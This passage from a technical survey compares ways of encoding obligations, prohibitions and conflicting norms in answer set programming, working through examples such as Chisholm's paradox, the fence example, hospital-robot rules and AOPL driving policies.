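The level-1 penalties that remove baseless obligations also discourage permitted actions that lead to well-founded ones. Suppose a hospital robot may borrow a trolley but must then return it. Borrowing the trolley creates an obligation, which carries a penalty of 1 at level 1, while leaving it alone carries none. The robot therefore leaves the trolley where it is in every optimal answer set, although no norm forbids borrowing it. A designer can offset this by encoding the robot's task as a separate obligation at level 2 or above.

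### Plato's dilemma

In Plato's dilemma, someone has two obligations and cannot fulfil both. For example, a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but their child needs to go to hospital. Standard deontic logic cannot handle such a conflict, but by common sense, the child comes first.

The program puts the two duties on different levels:

```
happens(emergency). act(help). act(meet).
:~ happens(emergency), -obl(help). [1@3, help]
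:~ -obl(meet). [1@2, meet]
:- do(help), do(meet).
```

The last line says that there is no time for both. That leaves three courses of action to compare, each with the cheapest set of obligations that fits it:

| The parent | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| helps the child, as an obligation | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| meets the friend, as an obligation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| does neither | 1 | 1 | 0 |

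The solver compares the highest level first, so the only optimal answer set is the one in which the parent helps the child. Without the fact `happens(emergency)`, the constraint at level 3 cannot apply, and the dinner becomes obligatory again. If both duties stood at level 2, the program would have two optimal answer sets, and the parent could choose either duty. Hatschka regards this as the right result when neither duty outranks the other, as when someone has promised one friend to meet Mary and another not to meet her.

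The program depends on the writer knowing what the parent can do. Without the last line, the optimal answer set contains both obligations with no penalty at level 2 or 3, even though they require the parent to be in two places at once. The output would not show the conflict.

### From a ranking to levels

For more than two obligations, Hatschka and colleagues derive the levels from a graph. Each obligation is a node, and an arrow runs from O′ to O if O′ is strictly more important than O. The graph must not contain a cycle. Obligations with no outgoing arrows outrank no others and get level 2. After removing them, one gives level 3 to the obligations that now have no outgoing arrows, and continues in this way until none are left. An obligation's level is therefore 2 plus the number of obligations in the longest chain below it.

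Hatschka tried this on eight simplified rules for a driver. He went through the rules looking for pairs that a driver could not obey at the same time and ranked the members of each pair he found. The five rankings produce three levels:

| Obligation | Outranks | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Move out of the way of an ambulance | stopping at a red light; giving first aid | 4 |
| Stop at a red light | not holding up traffic | 3 |
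| Give first aid in a medical emergency | not holding up traffic; reporting damage | 3 |
| Do not hold up traffic by stopping, except to let a car merge | nothing | 2 |
| After causing damage, drive straight to the police to report it | nothing | 2 |
| Do not cause damage | nothing | 2 |
| Carry licence and registration, unless you have proof of their theft | nothing | 2 |
| In winter, have winter or all-season tyres | nothing | 2 |

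He then ran the program on three situations. In the first, the driver has damaged a car and comes across a medical emergency. The program makes first aid obligatory and drops the duty to drive straight to the police. In the second, an ambulance approaches while somebody needs first aid, and the driver has to make way because the ambulance crew can help better. The third combines a red light with stolen papers and winter weather. The derived obligations matched his expectations each time. These tests show that the templates can be combined, but they involve only conflicts he had already ranked, so they give little evidence about how the program handles situations he had not thought of.

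### When weights are needed

Levels are too crude if several minor duties together can matter as much as a major one. A duty at level 3 outweighs any number of duties at level 2. For such cases Hatschka and colleagues put all the duties on the same level and give them different weights. If three minor duties are compatible with one another, conflict with a major one, and are together equally important, each minor duty gets a weight k and the major duty gets 3k:

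```
:~ -obl(minor1). [1@2, minor1]
:~ -obl(minor2). [1@2, minor2]
:~ -obl(minor3). [1@2, minor3]
:~ -obl(major).  [3@2, major]
```

Fulfilling the major duty means giving up all three minor ones, and vice versa. Either choice incurs a penalty of 3, so the two tie at level 2.

However, the core breaks this tie. An answer set with three obligations has a penalty of 3 at level 1, while one with a single obligation has a penalty of only 1. The major duty therefore always prevails, although the writer meant the two sides to be equal. The same thing happens in an example from the thesis with weights of 3, 2 and 1. Hatschka expects both the heaviest duty alone and the two lighter ones together to be optimal, but under the rules of the core only the first is. If three minor duties together should outweigh the major one but two should not, the writer can give each minor duty a weight of 2 and the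 major one a weight of 5. A real tie would require changing the core.

In discussing this example, Hatschka warns that numbering duties in order of importance can have unintended results. Weights of 3, 2 and 1 put three duties in order, but they also make the second and third together count as much as the first, which the ranking alone does not imply.

### The fence by the sea

The fence example, which Prakken and Sergot published in 1996, combines an exception with a contrary-to-duty obligation. Under the rules for a holiday cottage, there must be no fence, if there is a fence it must be white, and there may be a fence if the cottage is by the sea. Standard deontic logic fails on the second rule because a duty to have a white fence implies a duty to have a fence, which contradicts the first rule.

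In ASP, the rules become:

```
act(fence). act(white_fence).
do(fence) :- do(white_fence).
:~ -forb(fence), not by_sea. [1@2, fence]
:~ do(fence), -obl(white_fence), not by_sea. [1@2, white]
```

The second line defines a white fence as a fence. Hatschka's listing omits this line, and without it one of the optimal answer sets for an inland cottage has a white fence but no fence. The third line is the ban with its exception, and the fourth is the contrary-to-duty obligation.

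| Situation | Fence forbidden? | White fence obligatory? | Penalty at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inland, nobody has put up a fence | yes | no | 0 |
| Inland, there is a fence | no | yes | 1 |
| By the sea, there is a fence | no | no | 0 |

By the sea, the two optimal answer sets, one with a white fence and one with a fence of another colour, carry no penalty. Inland, even a white fence incurs a penalty of 1. Painting the fence white avoids a second penalty but does not remove the first. Hatschka compares this to forgetting a friend's birthday, where one should still congratulate the friend a few days later, but doing so on the day would have been better.

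It is tempting to treat the white fence as another exception, so that the ban reads "no fence unless it is white":

```
:~ -forb(fence), not do(white_fence). [1@2, fence]
```

An inland owner can now put up a white fence without a penalty at any level, because the ban does not apply when there is a white fence. If there is no fence, the ban applies and adds a penalty of 1 at level 1. The only optimal answer set is therefore the one in which the owner builds a white fence, which is the opposite of what the rules were meant to achieve.

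The exception for the sea has to appear in both weak constraints of the correct program. The fence itself triggers the contrary-to-duty template, whose body contains `do(fence)` but no condition about a violation. If the writer forgot `not by_sea` in the last line, the owner of a legal fence by the sea would have to paint it white. Anyone who later adds an exception to a norm therefore has to add it to every contrary-to-duty obligation that depends on the norm. Hatschka and colleagues say this example showed them the difference between the two kinds of rule.

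### What happens to a violated norm

The core discards every answer set in which the agent fails to act on an obligation or does something forbidden. A violated norm must therefore be represented in some other way. In the second row of the table above, the owner has broken the ban, and the answer set contains `-forb(fence)`, meaning that the fence is not forbidden. The answer set in the third row, where the fence is legal, contains the same atom. In Plato's dilemma, the broken promise likewise appears as `-obl(meet)`.

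Hatschka defends this as a matter of definition. An action counts as obligatory only if taking it is part of the best way to act under all the norms, and a less important obligation that stands in the way is waived. This reasonably describes the dinner promise, which gives way to a stronger duty. It fits the inland fence badly, because the owner broke the rule when no stronger norm required the fence.

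The violation does show in the penalty, which the solver reports as 1 at level 2 for the illegal fence and 0 for the legal one. But the total does not identify which norm was violated, which is one reason decisions based on soft constraints can be hard to explain. Finding the norm requires checking which weak constraints have true bodies, and even this check does not distinguish a waived promise from a broken ban.

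The driving program records a collision that has already occurred as the event `happens(damage)` instead of the agent's action `do(damage)`. The prohibition on causing damage then stays in the answer set, and the duty to report the collision arises as it should unless a stronger duty prevents it. But the collision carries no penalty under the prohibition, which now concerns further damage.

Other designs keep the norm and its violation side by side. In the hospital example, the prohibition came from an ordinary rule and remained in the answer set when the robot broke it. Hatschka also mentions an earlier agent language by Subrahmanian and colleagues, in which an obligation can hold although the agent does not fulfil it. A writer who uses the common core can add a record of violations by hand:

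```
violated(fence) :- do(fence), not by_sea.
```

This rule leaves the choice of action unchanged and distinguishes the illegal fence from the legal one, but the conditions of the norm now appear in two places, and the writer has to keep them consistent. That seems worth the trouble if somebody will later want to review the agent's violations.

### What the numbers demand of the rule writer

Hatschka and colleagues name program size as a main limitation. The templates are short, but they apply to actions, and an ordinary norm may rule out different actions in different circumstances. In their tests on the video game Pac-Man, the thesis version of a ban on eating one of the ghosts needed 32 weak constraints to cover the directions and distances from which Pac-Man could run into that ghost.

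Duties to maintain a condition are awkward for a related reason. To "see to it that the child stays dry", the agent must not pour water on the child, and it may also have to keep the child indoors because it is about to rain. The core does not represent time, so the writer would have to work out in advance which actions could leave the child wet and under what circumstances. The paper suggests that extensions of ASP with temporal logic, which can express what must hold over a period, may be preferable for such duties.

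The third limitation is that the numbers make all obligations comparable, even those that nobody has ranked against each other. This caused no trouble in Hatschka and colleagues' examples, but they accept that some norm systems may need incomparable solutions. They suggest asprin, an extension of the solver clasp with more flexible preferences, as a possible way to allow this.

In the driving rules, a rule can get low priority without having been compared with the rules above it. "Do not cause damage" is at level 2 because Hatschka found no rule that conflicted with it, and his method puts such rules on the lowest level available. Making way for an ambulance is at level 4. If a driver can make way only by hitting another car, the optimal answer set has the driver hit the car, because the solver gives higher levels priority. This may be right in some emergencies, but the ranking is not based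 on a judgment that making way matters more than avoiding damage.

Adding a norm can also change the order of existing ones. Suppose the writer adds a courtesy, such as thanking other drivers with a wave, and ranks it below keeping traffic moving. The courtesy gets level 2, and the ban on holding up traffic rises from level 2 to level 3. The ban on causing damage stays at level 2, so it now ranks below the ban on holding up traffic instead of equal to it. Under the program, a driver who can avoid a collision only by stopping should now drive on.

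The writer therefore needs to know which actions exclude one another, which norm prevails in each conflict, and how many minor violations equal a major one. Eight obligations form 28 pairs, and a hundred would form 4,950. Checking pairs is not always enough, since three duties can be impossible to fulfil together even if any two are compatible. It is sensible to compare serious norms such as "do not cause damage" explicitly with all the others, even where no conflict is apparent, and to repeat the old test situations whenever a new norm changes the levels.

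## Norms as constraints that can be switched off, and as deontic operators

Weights make every norm comparable with every other, and under Hatschka's common core a broken norm no longer appears in the answer set. A designer can avoid weights by writing norms as hard constraints that can be switched off, by representing obligations and prohibitions with their own atoms, or by ranking norms only in pairs.

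### Obligations as hard constraints

Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues propose the most direct encoding, in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*. An obligation to do p becomes a hard constraint that discards every answer set without p:

```
:- not p.
```

A prohibition becomes `:- not -p.`, so the program has to establish that the agent does not do p. These constraints only check the agent's actions, so another rule has to supply them, usually as a choice. Gupta and colleagues use the goal-directed system s(CASP), in which the programmer declares an atom "abducible" to let the solver assume it or leave it out. They warn against encoding an obligation to do p as `p :- not -p.`, because the program would then derive that the agent had done its duty even with no information about the agent.

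Nobody can violate a plain hard constraint. If some condition c should cancel the obligation, Gupta and colleagues therefore write it like this:

```
c :- not p, not c.
```

This is an odd loop over negation, because c depends on itself through an odd number of negations. It behaves like the rule `p :- not p.`, which has no answer set, but only under certain conditions:

- If p holds, the body is false and the rule has no effect.
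- If p does not hold and nothing else supports c, there is no answer set, since neither assuming c nor leaving it out passes the test.
- If another rule or a fact derives c, the reduct drops the odd loop, but c has support from elsewhere. The answer set survives without p.

The loop never supports c, so it has the same effect as the constraint `:- not p, not c.`, which Gupta and colleagues mention as a simpler form.

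### Chisholm's paradox

Their main test is a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963:

- Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
- It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
- If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- He does not go.

The four statements sound compatible, but they are inconsistent in standard deontic logic. The first two imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours, and the last two imply that he ought not to. Axiom D of this logic rules out such a pair of duties.

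In ASP, with a choice rule in place of the abducibles, the three norms become:

```
{go; -go; tell; -tell}.
-go :- not go, not -go.
:- go, not tell.
:- -go, not -tell.
```

Jones can go, not go, or leave the matter open, and has the same three options for telling, which makes nine combinations. The table gives the line that excludes each combination.

| | `tell` | `-tell` | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
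| `go` | answer set | line 3 | line 3 |
| `-go` | line 4 | answer set | line 4 |
| Neither | line 2 | line 2 | line 2 |

The admissible answer sets are {go, tell} and {-go, -tell}. Adding the fact `-go.` no longer produces a contradiction. It leaves only {-go, -tell}, in which Jones stays at home and does not announce a visit.

Some earlier solutions rely on time, so that Jones ought to tell his neighbours until he fails to set out, and ought not to afterwards. Prakken and Sergot responded with a version that has no sequence of events: there ought to be no dog; if there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign; if there is a dog, there ought to be a warning sign; and there is a dog. The odd-loop encoding handles this version too and returns {dog, warning_sign}.

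### Whether the duty still counts as broken

Besides avoiding a contradiction, the program should show that Jones has done something wrong, but the answer set {-go, -tell} does not. Deleting line 2, the duty to go, while keeping the fact `-go.` leaves the answer set unchanged, so it does not distinguish a Jones who broke this duty from one who never had it.

Line 2 has the same effect as `:- not go, not -go.`, which only requires the program to settle whether Jones goes. If his duty were instead to stay away, the same recipe would give `go :- not -go, not go.`, which reduces to the same constraint. So when violating a norm is what cancels it, a duty to go and a ban on going have identical effects. Without the fact `-go.`, the program has both answer sets and does not rank the one in which Jones helps above the other.

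Gupta and colleagues also give a version with a separate name for the cancelling condition, to make the mechanism easier to see:

```
ignore_obligation :- not go, not ignore_obligation.
ignore_obligation :- -go.
```

This version works better than its presentation suggests. The answer sets are now {go, tell} and {-go, -tell, ignore_obligation}, so ignore_obligation appears exactly when Jones fails to go. A designer could attach a weak constraint to that atom to make the solver prefer the answer set in which Jones helps.

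The atom still does not distinguish a violation from an excuse. In another of their puzzles, someone owes ten dollars tonight but has gambled everything away. The condition `broke` cancels the duty to pay, and the debtor's answer set contains only `broke`. The answer set would be the same if a thief had taken the money.

In Gupta and colleagues' longest example, John has borrowed a friend's car and must return it by noon, with the battery as full as before. Each duty has its own cancelling atom, such as `fail_to_return_by_noon`, and separate rules derive these atoms from causes such as a wreck, an illness or a lack of money. Gupta and colleagues work through eight stories. In one, the borrower falls ill at eight and returns the car at two in the afternoon, and the output contains `fail_to_return_by_noon` with its derivation. None of the stories is about a borrower who is late for no good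 reason. The program has no answer set for that case, because no listed cause supports the failure. The encoding therefore allows only the violations that the designer has foreseen.

They deliberately leave out a general violation atom. In 1958 Alan Anderson proposed defining an obligation by the sanction that follows if the agent fails to meet it. The standard objection is that some duties, such as kindness to strangers, carry no sanction. But an atom that only records a breach implies no punishment, so this objection is not a reason to leave it out.

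### Where the "ought" stands

Chisholm worded his conditional norms differently on purpose. In "it ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them", the "ought" covers the whole conditional. In "if he does not go, he ought not to tell them", it covers only the consequence. Gupta and colleagues translate both patterns into the same constraint, with Q as the condition:

```
:- Q, not p.
```

They note the coincidence and explain the difference in terms of possible worlds. When the "ought" covers the whole conditional, one evaluates both Q and p in the worlds where all is as it should be. When it covers only the consequence, one evaluates Q in the actual world and p in those worlds. An answer set contains a single state of affairs, so it cannot represent this distinction.

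An inference disappears with it. Suppose Jones has not decided anything yet, and a neighbour wants to know whether Jones ought to call ahead. On the wide reading he ought to, because the duty to go carries over to what going requires. Logicians call this deontic detachment. On the narrow reading, the duty to call follows only once he actually goes, which is factual detachment. The program above cannot give the wide reading's answer, because `tell` belongs to only one of the two answer sets.

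With the unbreakable constraint `:- not go.`, every answer set would contain `tell`. Gupta and colleagues use this fact to show that their encoding satisfies the corresponding axiom of standard deontic logic. The inference no longer holds if the duty can be broken.

### Obligation and prohibition as separate atoms

*Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation* (Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre, 2023) separates what is the case from what ought to be. For each atom p, it adds one atom for "p is obligatory" and another for "p is forbidden". In an ASP program these become `ob(p)` and `fb(p)`, alongside `h(p)` for "p holds". No built-in rule derives `h(p)` from `ob(p)`, so an obligation can be in force while unfulfilled.

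Their template for conditional duties combines both kinds of detachment. Applied to Jones, it gives:

```
ob(go).
ob(tell) :- h(go).
ob(tell) :- ob(go), not -h(go).
fb(tell) :- -h(go).
```

The template also produces a rule that derives `fb(tell)` from a ban on going, but this rule has no effect here. When it is not known whether Jones will go, the answer set is {ob(go), ob(tell)}, so Jones ought to go and to announce his visit. Adding `-h(go).` changes the answer set to {-h(go), ob(go), fb(tell)}. Jones now ought not to announce a visit, but he still ought to go, even though he has not gone.

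The original duty must still hold after it is breached so that consequences of the breach, such as a fine, can be derived. Some logics avoid the contradiction by withdrawing the duty, but this leaves no violation from which to derive the fine. Cabalar and colleagues call this the drowning problem. Their logic defines a violated prohibition as `fb(p)` together with `h(p)`, so one rule is enough to derive the fine.

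The condition `not -h(go)` helps prevent a contradiction. In this logic, "it ought to be that if Q then p" is equivalent to "if Q is obligatory, p is obligatory", so a literal translation of Chisholm's second statement would be `ob(tell) :- ob(go).` Once Jones has stayed at home, that rule still makes telling obligatory while another forbids it, which brings back the old contradiction. The added condition turns the statement into a default that no longer applies when Jones fails to go. This is a sensible reading, but the person writing the rules has to choose it.

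Gupta and colleagues see it as an advantage that their encoding maps obligations directly onto ASP, without the extra predicates that Cabalar and Hatschka each use. Gupta's encoding is shorter, but a user needs the extra predicates to query what Jones ought to do, as opposed to which courses of action the program admits.

### A weaker axiom against conflicting duties

Contrary-to-duty obligations put axiom D under strain, as in the fence example, where an illegal fence is forbidden but also, because it must be white, obligatory. Cabalar and colleagues replace D with a weaker constraint:

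```
:- ob(P), fb(P), not h(P), not -h(P).
```

It discards an answer set only if P is both obligatory and forbidden and the program has no information on whether P holds. They reason that conflicting instructions are useless to someone who has not yet acted. Once the fence is up, the owner has nothing left to decide and has both violated the ban and fulfilled the duty, so both facts can be recorded.

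The theory behind this is equilibrium logic, which David Pearce introduced in 1996 to define answer sets without the reduct. It uses pairs of sets, H and T, where T contains everything assumed and H, a subset of T, contains what has been proved. The expression `not p` is true when p is outside T. T is an equilibrium model if the program is satisfied when H equals T but not when H is any smaller subset of T, so every assumption is also proved. For ordinary programs, the equilibrium models are exactly the answer sets.

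Unlike the reduct, this definition covers arbitrary formulas, in which "or" and "if" can be nested freely. Cabalar and colleagues extend it to formulas in which "obligatory" and "forbidden" can appear anywhere, and prove that each such formula reduces to an ASP program. One drawback is that an obligation to do A or B means the same as "A is obligatory or B is obligatory", so if a guest must bring dessert or salad, there is a separate answer set for each dish, as with Hatschka's weights. Adding deontic atoms does not increase the worst-case complexity of deciding whether a program has an answer set.

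Cabalar and Moar implement the logic in *deolingo*, an extension of clingo in which a programmer writes atoms such as `&obligatory{white_fence}` and `&violated_prohibition{fence}`. The tool translates them into ordinary ASP, adds the weakened axiom, and sorts the output into facts, obligations and prohibitions. If two norms conflict and nobody has acted, clingo reports only that the program is unsatisfiable, which is little help in finding the conflict in a large rulebook. The `--weak` option therefore turns the axiom into a weak constraint and marks the atom that is both obligatory and forbidden. They demonstrate the tool on the fence example and give no running times.

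The original logic has no notion of time, so it cannot express deadlines. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) combines that logic with temporal equilibrium logic.

### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible logic settles conflicts by comparing the rules for and against a conclusion. As *Embedding Defeasible Logic into Logic Programming* sets out, a theory in this logic consists of facts, strict rules, defeasible rules, defeaters and a superiority relation:

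- The conclusion of a strict rule holds whenever its premises are beyond dispute. A ward in the hospital's east wing is in the hospital.
- The conclusion of a defeasible rule holds unless another rule rebuts it. During quiet hours the robot must stay out of the ward.
- A defeater can rebut a conclusion but never establishes one. An unconfirmed alarm might be enough to suspend the ban on entering without giving the robot permission to enter.
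- The superiority relation lists pairs of rules and says which one wins when they clash.

*Governing Governance* (2017) describes the proof procedure. One tests a conclusion by putting forward an argument for it, finding all the counterarguments, and looking for arguments that defeat each of them. Defeasible deontic logic, which Governatori and others developed, adds rules for obligations and permissions.

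Governatori (2024), in *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic*, implements the logic as a meta-program, meaning a program whose data are the rules of another language. The writer lists the norms as facts, and a fixed interpreter works out what follows. A stripped-down interpreter, far simpler than his, shows the principle:

```
holds(C) :- fact(C).
applicable(R) :- rule(R,_,_), holds(C) : needs(R,C).
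blocked(R) :- rule(R,_,L), rule(S,_,M), opposed(L,M),
              applicable(S), not superior(R,S).
holds(L) :- rule(R,defeasible,L), applicable(R), not blocked(R).
```

A rule is applicable if all its conditions hold. (The colon in the second line means "for every".) An applicable rule blocks any rule with an opposed conclusion, unless the opposed rule is superior to it. The conclusion of a defeasible rule holds if the rule is applicable and nothing blocks it. A defeater can block other rules through the third rule of the interpreter, but the fourth rule does not cover defeaters, so a defeater's own conclusion never holds.

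None of these lines are specific to a ward or a robot. The writer adds facts to introduce a norm, and one fact of the form `superior(r1,r2).` to settle a conflict. Ordinary ASP has no such superiority relation. Calegari and colleagues ran into this limitation in *Defeasible Systems in Legal Reasoning* when they encoded a doctor's liability for harming a patient. Two rules contradicted each other, and clingo returned no result until the researchers rewrote one rule with a default-negated condition for the doctor's correct use of knowledge.

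Unlike numerical levels, the superiority relation consists of pairs, so two norms that nobody has ranked remain unranked.

The logic has two versions, which differ in whether an unresolved conflict affects further conclusions. The code page, *Implementation of Defeasible Logic and Defeasible Deontic Logic in ASP (clingo)*, lists support for both. Suppose that one sensor indicates an emergency in the ward, another indicates that there is none, and neither is more reliable. Under ambiguity blocking, the program does not conclude that there is an emergency, so the permission to enter in emergencies does not apply and the robot must stay out. Under ambiguity propagation, the possible emergency still blocks the ban, and the program concludes neither that the robot must stay out nor that it may enter. A robot that treats anything not forbidden as permitted could then enter.

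Cabalar and colleagues criticised defeasible deontic logic in 2023 for its many types of rule, its complicated semantics and its need for a dedicated theorem prover. Governatori's implementation removes the need for a separate prover, and he evaluated its performance on a set of benchmarks. Cabalar and Moar object that his input language is not ASP, so an engineer with a working ASP scheduler cannot simply add norms to it, as they could with deolingo. This matters less if the norms are written first, by lawyers or managers who need to change the ranking without editing the program.

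### One set of norms in each encoding

The differences are easiest to see on a small example. A hospital robot has four norms:

1. During quiet hours, it must not enter the ward.
2. If it enters in breach of this ban, it must report the entry.
3. In an emergency, it may enter.
4. If it carries urgent medicine, it must enter.

The permission in norm 3 outranks the ban, but nobody has ranked norm 4 against it. With switchable constraints, the norms become:

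```
{enter; -enter; report}.
ban_off  :- quiet_hours, not -enter, not ban_off.
ban_off  :- quiet_hours, enter.
ban_off  :- emergency.
duty_off :- medicine, not enter, not duty_off.
duty_off :- medicine, -enter.
:- quiet_hours, enter, not emergency, not report.
```

In deontic equilibrium logic, the ban is a default that an explicit permission, `-fb(enter)`, removes:

```
fb(enter)  :- quiet_hours, not -fb(enter).
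ob(report) :- fb(enter), h(enter).
-fb(enter) :- emergency.
ob(enter)  :- medicine.
:- ob(P), fb(P), not h(P), not -h(P).
```

For the defeasible interpreter, they are facts:

```
rule(n1,defeasible,forb(enter)). needs(n1,quiet_hours).
rule(n2,defeasible,obl(report)). needs(n2,forb(enter)).
                                 needs(n2,enter).
rule(n3,defeasible,perm(enter)). needs(n3,emergency).
rule(n4,defeasible,obl(enter)).  needs(n4,medicine).
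superior(n3,n1).
```

Further facts declare `forb(enter)` opposed to `perm(enter)` and to `obl(enter)`, in both directions. The table shows what each program concludes during quiet hours.

| Situation | Switchable constraints | Deontic equilibrium logic | Defeasible deontic logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot has entered | `enter`, `ban_off`, `report` | `h(enter)`, `fb(enter)`, `ob(report)` | `enter`, `forb(enter)`, `obl(report)` |
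| It has entered in an emergency | `enter`, `ban_off`; reporting is optional | `h(enter)`, `-fb(enter)` | `enter`, `perm(enter)` |
| It carries medicine and has not yet acted | it enters and reports, or it stays out | no answer set | neither the ban nor the duty |

Both deontic logics record the violation in the first row as a ban alongside the forbidden act. With switchable constraints, the atom `ban_off` appears in the emergency as well, so an auditor could not use it to count breaches. The atom `report` there means that the robot reports, whereas `ob(report)` means that it ought to. If the robot enters but does not report it, the constraint program has no answer set, while the other two still include the duty to report.

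The medicine example shows how each approach handles an unresolved conflict. The constraints produce both courses of action, much like Wright's two possible judgments on the minor who killed someone. In the defeasible interpreter, the two norms block each other, and the single answer set contains neither. Adding `superior(n4,n1).` makes entering obligatory and removes the ban, so the robot has nothing to report.

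Deontic equilibrium logic rejects the situation as a dilemma, but this safeguard can fail when the program also chooses the robot's actions. Suppose a designer adds the choice rule `{h(enter)}.` If the robot does not enter, the answer set contains neither `h(enter)` nor `-h(enter)`, so the weakened axiom discards it. Only the answer set in which the robot enters remains, which favours the medicine even though no norm gives it priority. Adding the rule `-h(enter) :- not h(enter).` fixes this by making staying out count as information, so both courses of action are available. However, the axiom then no longer exposes the conflict, because every answer set contains either `h(enter)` or `-h(enter)`.

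The constraint encoding fits permission worst. Gupta and colleagues translate "p is permitted" as `:- -p.`, which for norm 3 would give `:- emergency, -enter.` This discards every answer set in which the robot definitely stays out in an emergency. If every answer set contains either `enter` or `-enter`, the permission becomes a duty to enter. The program above avoids this by using the emergency only to switch off the ban.

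In deontic equilibrium logic, a designer can choose between weak and strong permission for each action. A robot with the rule `h(enter) :- not fb(enter).` enters whenever no ban applies, while one with `h(enter) :- -fb(enter).` enters only with explicit permission. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) draws the same distinction for defeasible logic, where explicit permissions work as exceptions to prohibitions, as norm 3 does.

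Weak permission is risky when conflicts between norms are unresolved. If the ban and the duty to deliver the medicine block each other, neither a prohibition on entering nor an obligation to enter follows, so a robot that relies on weak permission is free to enter or stay out. On Wright's view, someone with authority should have decided the matter first. A designer who uses the defeasible interpreter can find such cases by adding a rule that reports every pair of applicable, opposed norms that has no ranking.

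## A policy language compiled into ASP

Governatori's interpreter treats norms as data, so a few extra rules can search a rulebook for conflicts before any agent uses it. The Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL) allows similar searches. Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo designed it in 2008 for agents that act in a changing environment. An author writes norms in a small special-purpose language, and a translation into ASP determines what they mean. Users of AOPL call a set of norms a policy. (A norm policy has nothing to do with the learned policy of a reinforcement-learning agent, which maps states to actions.)

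AOPL covers only the norms. A separate program describes the environment, including the agent's actions and the fluents (properties that can change over time, such as a robot's location). A state assigns true or false to every fluent.

### Statements and what overrides what

| Form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `permitted(e) if cond` | permission |
| `-permitted(e) if cond` | prohibition |
| `obl(h) if cond` | obligation |
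| `-obl(h) if cond` | dispensation, or release from a duty |
| `d: normally ... if cond` | a defeasible version of any of these, with the label d |
| `prefer(d1, d2)` | d1 overrides d2 |

Here e is an action and h is either an action or its omission, so `obl(-enter)` obliges the robot not to enter. A rule without "normally" is strict and overrides any defeasible rule with the opposite conclusion. Between defeasible rules, `prefer(d1, d2)` disables d2 whenever d1's condition is true. Preferences cannot involve strict rules, so two strict rules with opposite conclusions contradict each other.

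*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) uses AOPL to write driving rules for a simulated car on a small street grid. One defeasible rule permits driving through a green light. Another forbids exceeding the speed limit by more than 5 mph where the limit is below 55 mph. The second rule is preferred over the first, so a green light does not permit speeding.

In AOPL, "strict" means only that a rule has no exceptions. An agent can break a strict rule just as it can break a defeasible one, and doing so does not rule out the answer set. A strict prohibition is therefore much weaker than a hard constraint.

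AOPL does not treat "not permitted to enter" and "obliged not to enter" as equivalent. A policy writer who wants them to be equivalent can add two rules that derive each from the other. Without those rules, a policy can forbid an action and require it at the same time.

### One norm from text to violation

Gelfond and Lobo translated each norm directly into an ASP rule with `permitted` or `obl` in its head. *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies* (Inclezan, 2023) replaced this with a reified translation, which turns each norm into facts about its label, type, head and conditions. Tummala and Inclezan added time steps and wrote a Python program to do the translation.

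Take the rule that the car must stop when pedestrians are crossing. In AOPL, with L for a location, it reads:

```
r6(L): obl(stop(L)) if pedestrians_are_crossing(L).
```

The translator turns it into four lines:

```
rule(r6(L)) :- action(stop(L)).
type(r6(L), strict) :- rule(r6(L)).
head(r6(L), obl(stop(L))) :- rule(r6(L)).
mbr(b(r6(L)), pedestrians_are_crossing(L)) :- rule(r6(L)).
```

The term `b(r6(L))` stands for the rule's conditions as a whole, and `mbr`, short for "member", lists them one at a time. A second part of the program is the same for every policy. Slightly simplified, the lines that matter for this norm are:

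```
-holds(b(R),I) :- mbr(b(R),F), fluent(F), -holds(F,I).
holds(b(R),I)  :- rule(R), step(I), not -holds(b(R),I).
holds(R,I)     :- type(R,strict), holds(b(R),I).
holds(H,I)     :- holds(R,I), head(R,H).
```

A rule's conditions hold at step I unless one of them is false at that step. If a strict rule's conditions hold, the rule applies and its head holds too. A defeasible rule also requires that the opposite of its head does not hold and that no preferred rule has switched it off.

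Suppose the car is at location 5 at step 1 and pedestrians are crossing there. The solver derives `holds(b(r6(5)),1)`, then `holds(r6(5),1)`, and finally `holds(obl(stop(5)),1)`. One more rule compares this duty with what the car does:

```
violated(R,I) :- holds(R,I), head(R,obl(E)), action(E),
                 not occurs(E,I).
```

If the car's plan contains `occurs(stop(5),1)`, no violation is derived. If the car drives on, the answer set contains `violated(r6(5),1)`, which shows which norm was violated and when. Tummala and Inclezan's predicate also includes a penalty. Once the pedestrians have left, the condition is false and the duty no longer applies.

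The second line of the fixed part makes the conditions hold unless one of them is known to be false, so a car with no information about pedestrians has to stop. This is cautious when the rule is a duty to stop, but the same line would permit the car to drive when it does not know the colour of the light. Inclezan's 2023 version counts the conditions known to be true and applies a rule only if all are, so the car would have neither the duty to stop nor the permission to drive. The two versions agree when every fluent has a known value, as both papers assume.

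The pedestrian rule also omits the car's location. Taken literally, it obliges a car at location 5 to stop at location 9 if somebody is crossing there. In a revised version, Tummala and Inclezan apply a norm only if the agent could physically perform the action. They did this to save computing time, but it also removes such impossible duties. The program treats an action as possible unless it derives `-occurs` for that action. If a programmer also used `-occurs` for actions the agent merely chose not to take, the program would drop every duty the agent neglected and record no violation.

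### Consistent and categorical policies

Gelfond and Lobo call a policy consistent if its translation has at least one answer set in every possible state, and categorical if it has exactly one. A policy with two opposed defeasible rules can be consistent without being categorical:

```
d1: normally -permitted(enter) if quiet_hours.
d2: normally permitted(enter) if medicine.
```

In the original translation, each rule gives way to the other's conclusion:

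```
-permitted(enter) :- quiet_hours, not ab(d1), not permitted(enter).
permitted(enter)  :- medicine, not ab(d2), not -permitted(enter).
```

The atom `ab(d1)` means that an exception to d1 applies. When a robot carries medicine during quiet hours, the program has two answer sets, one that permits entry and one that forbids it. The second answer set shows that the policy's author has not decided which rule prevails. In Governatori's logic, the two norms would instead block each other. Adding `prefer(d2, d1).` produces the line `ab(d1) :- medicine.` and leaves only the answer set that permits entry.

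The answer sets also determine how well a single action complies with the policy's permissions and prohibitions:

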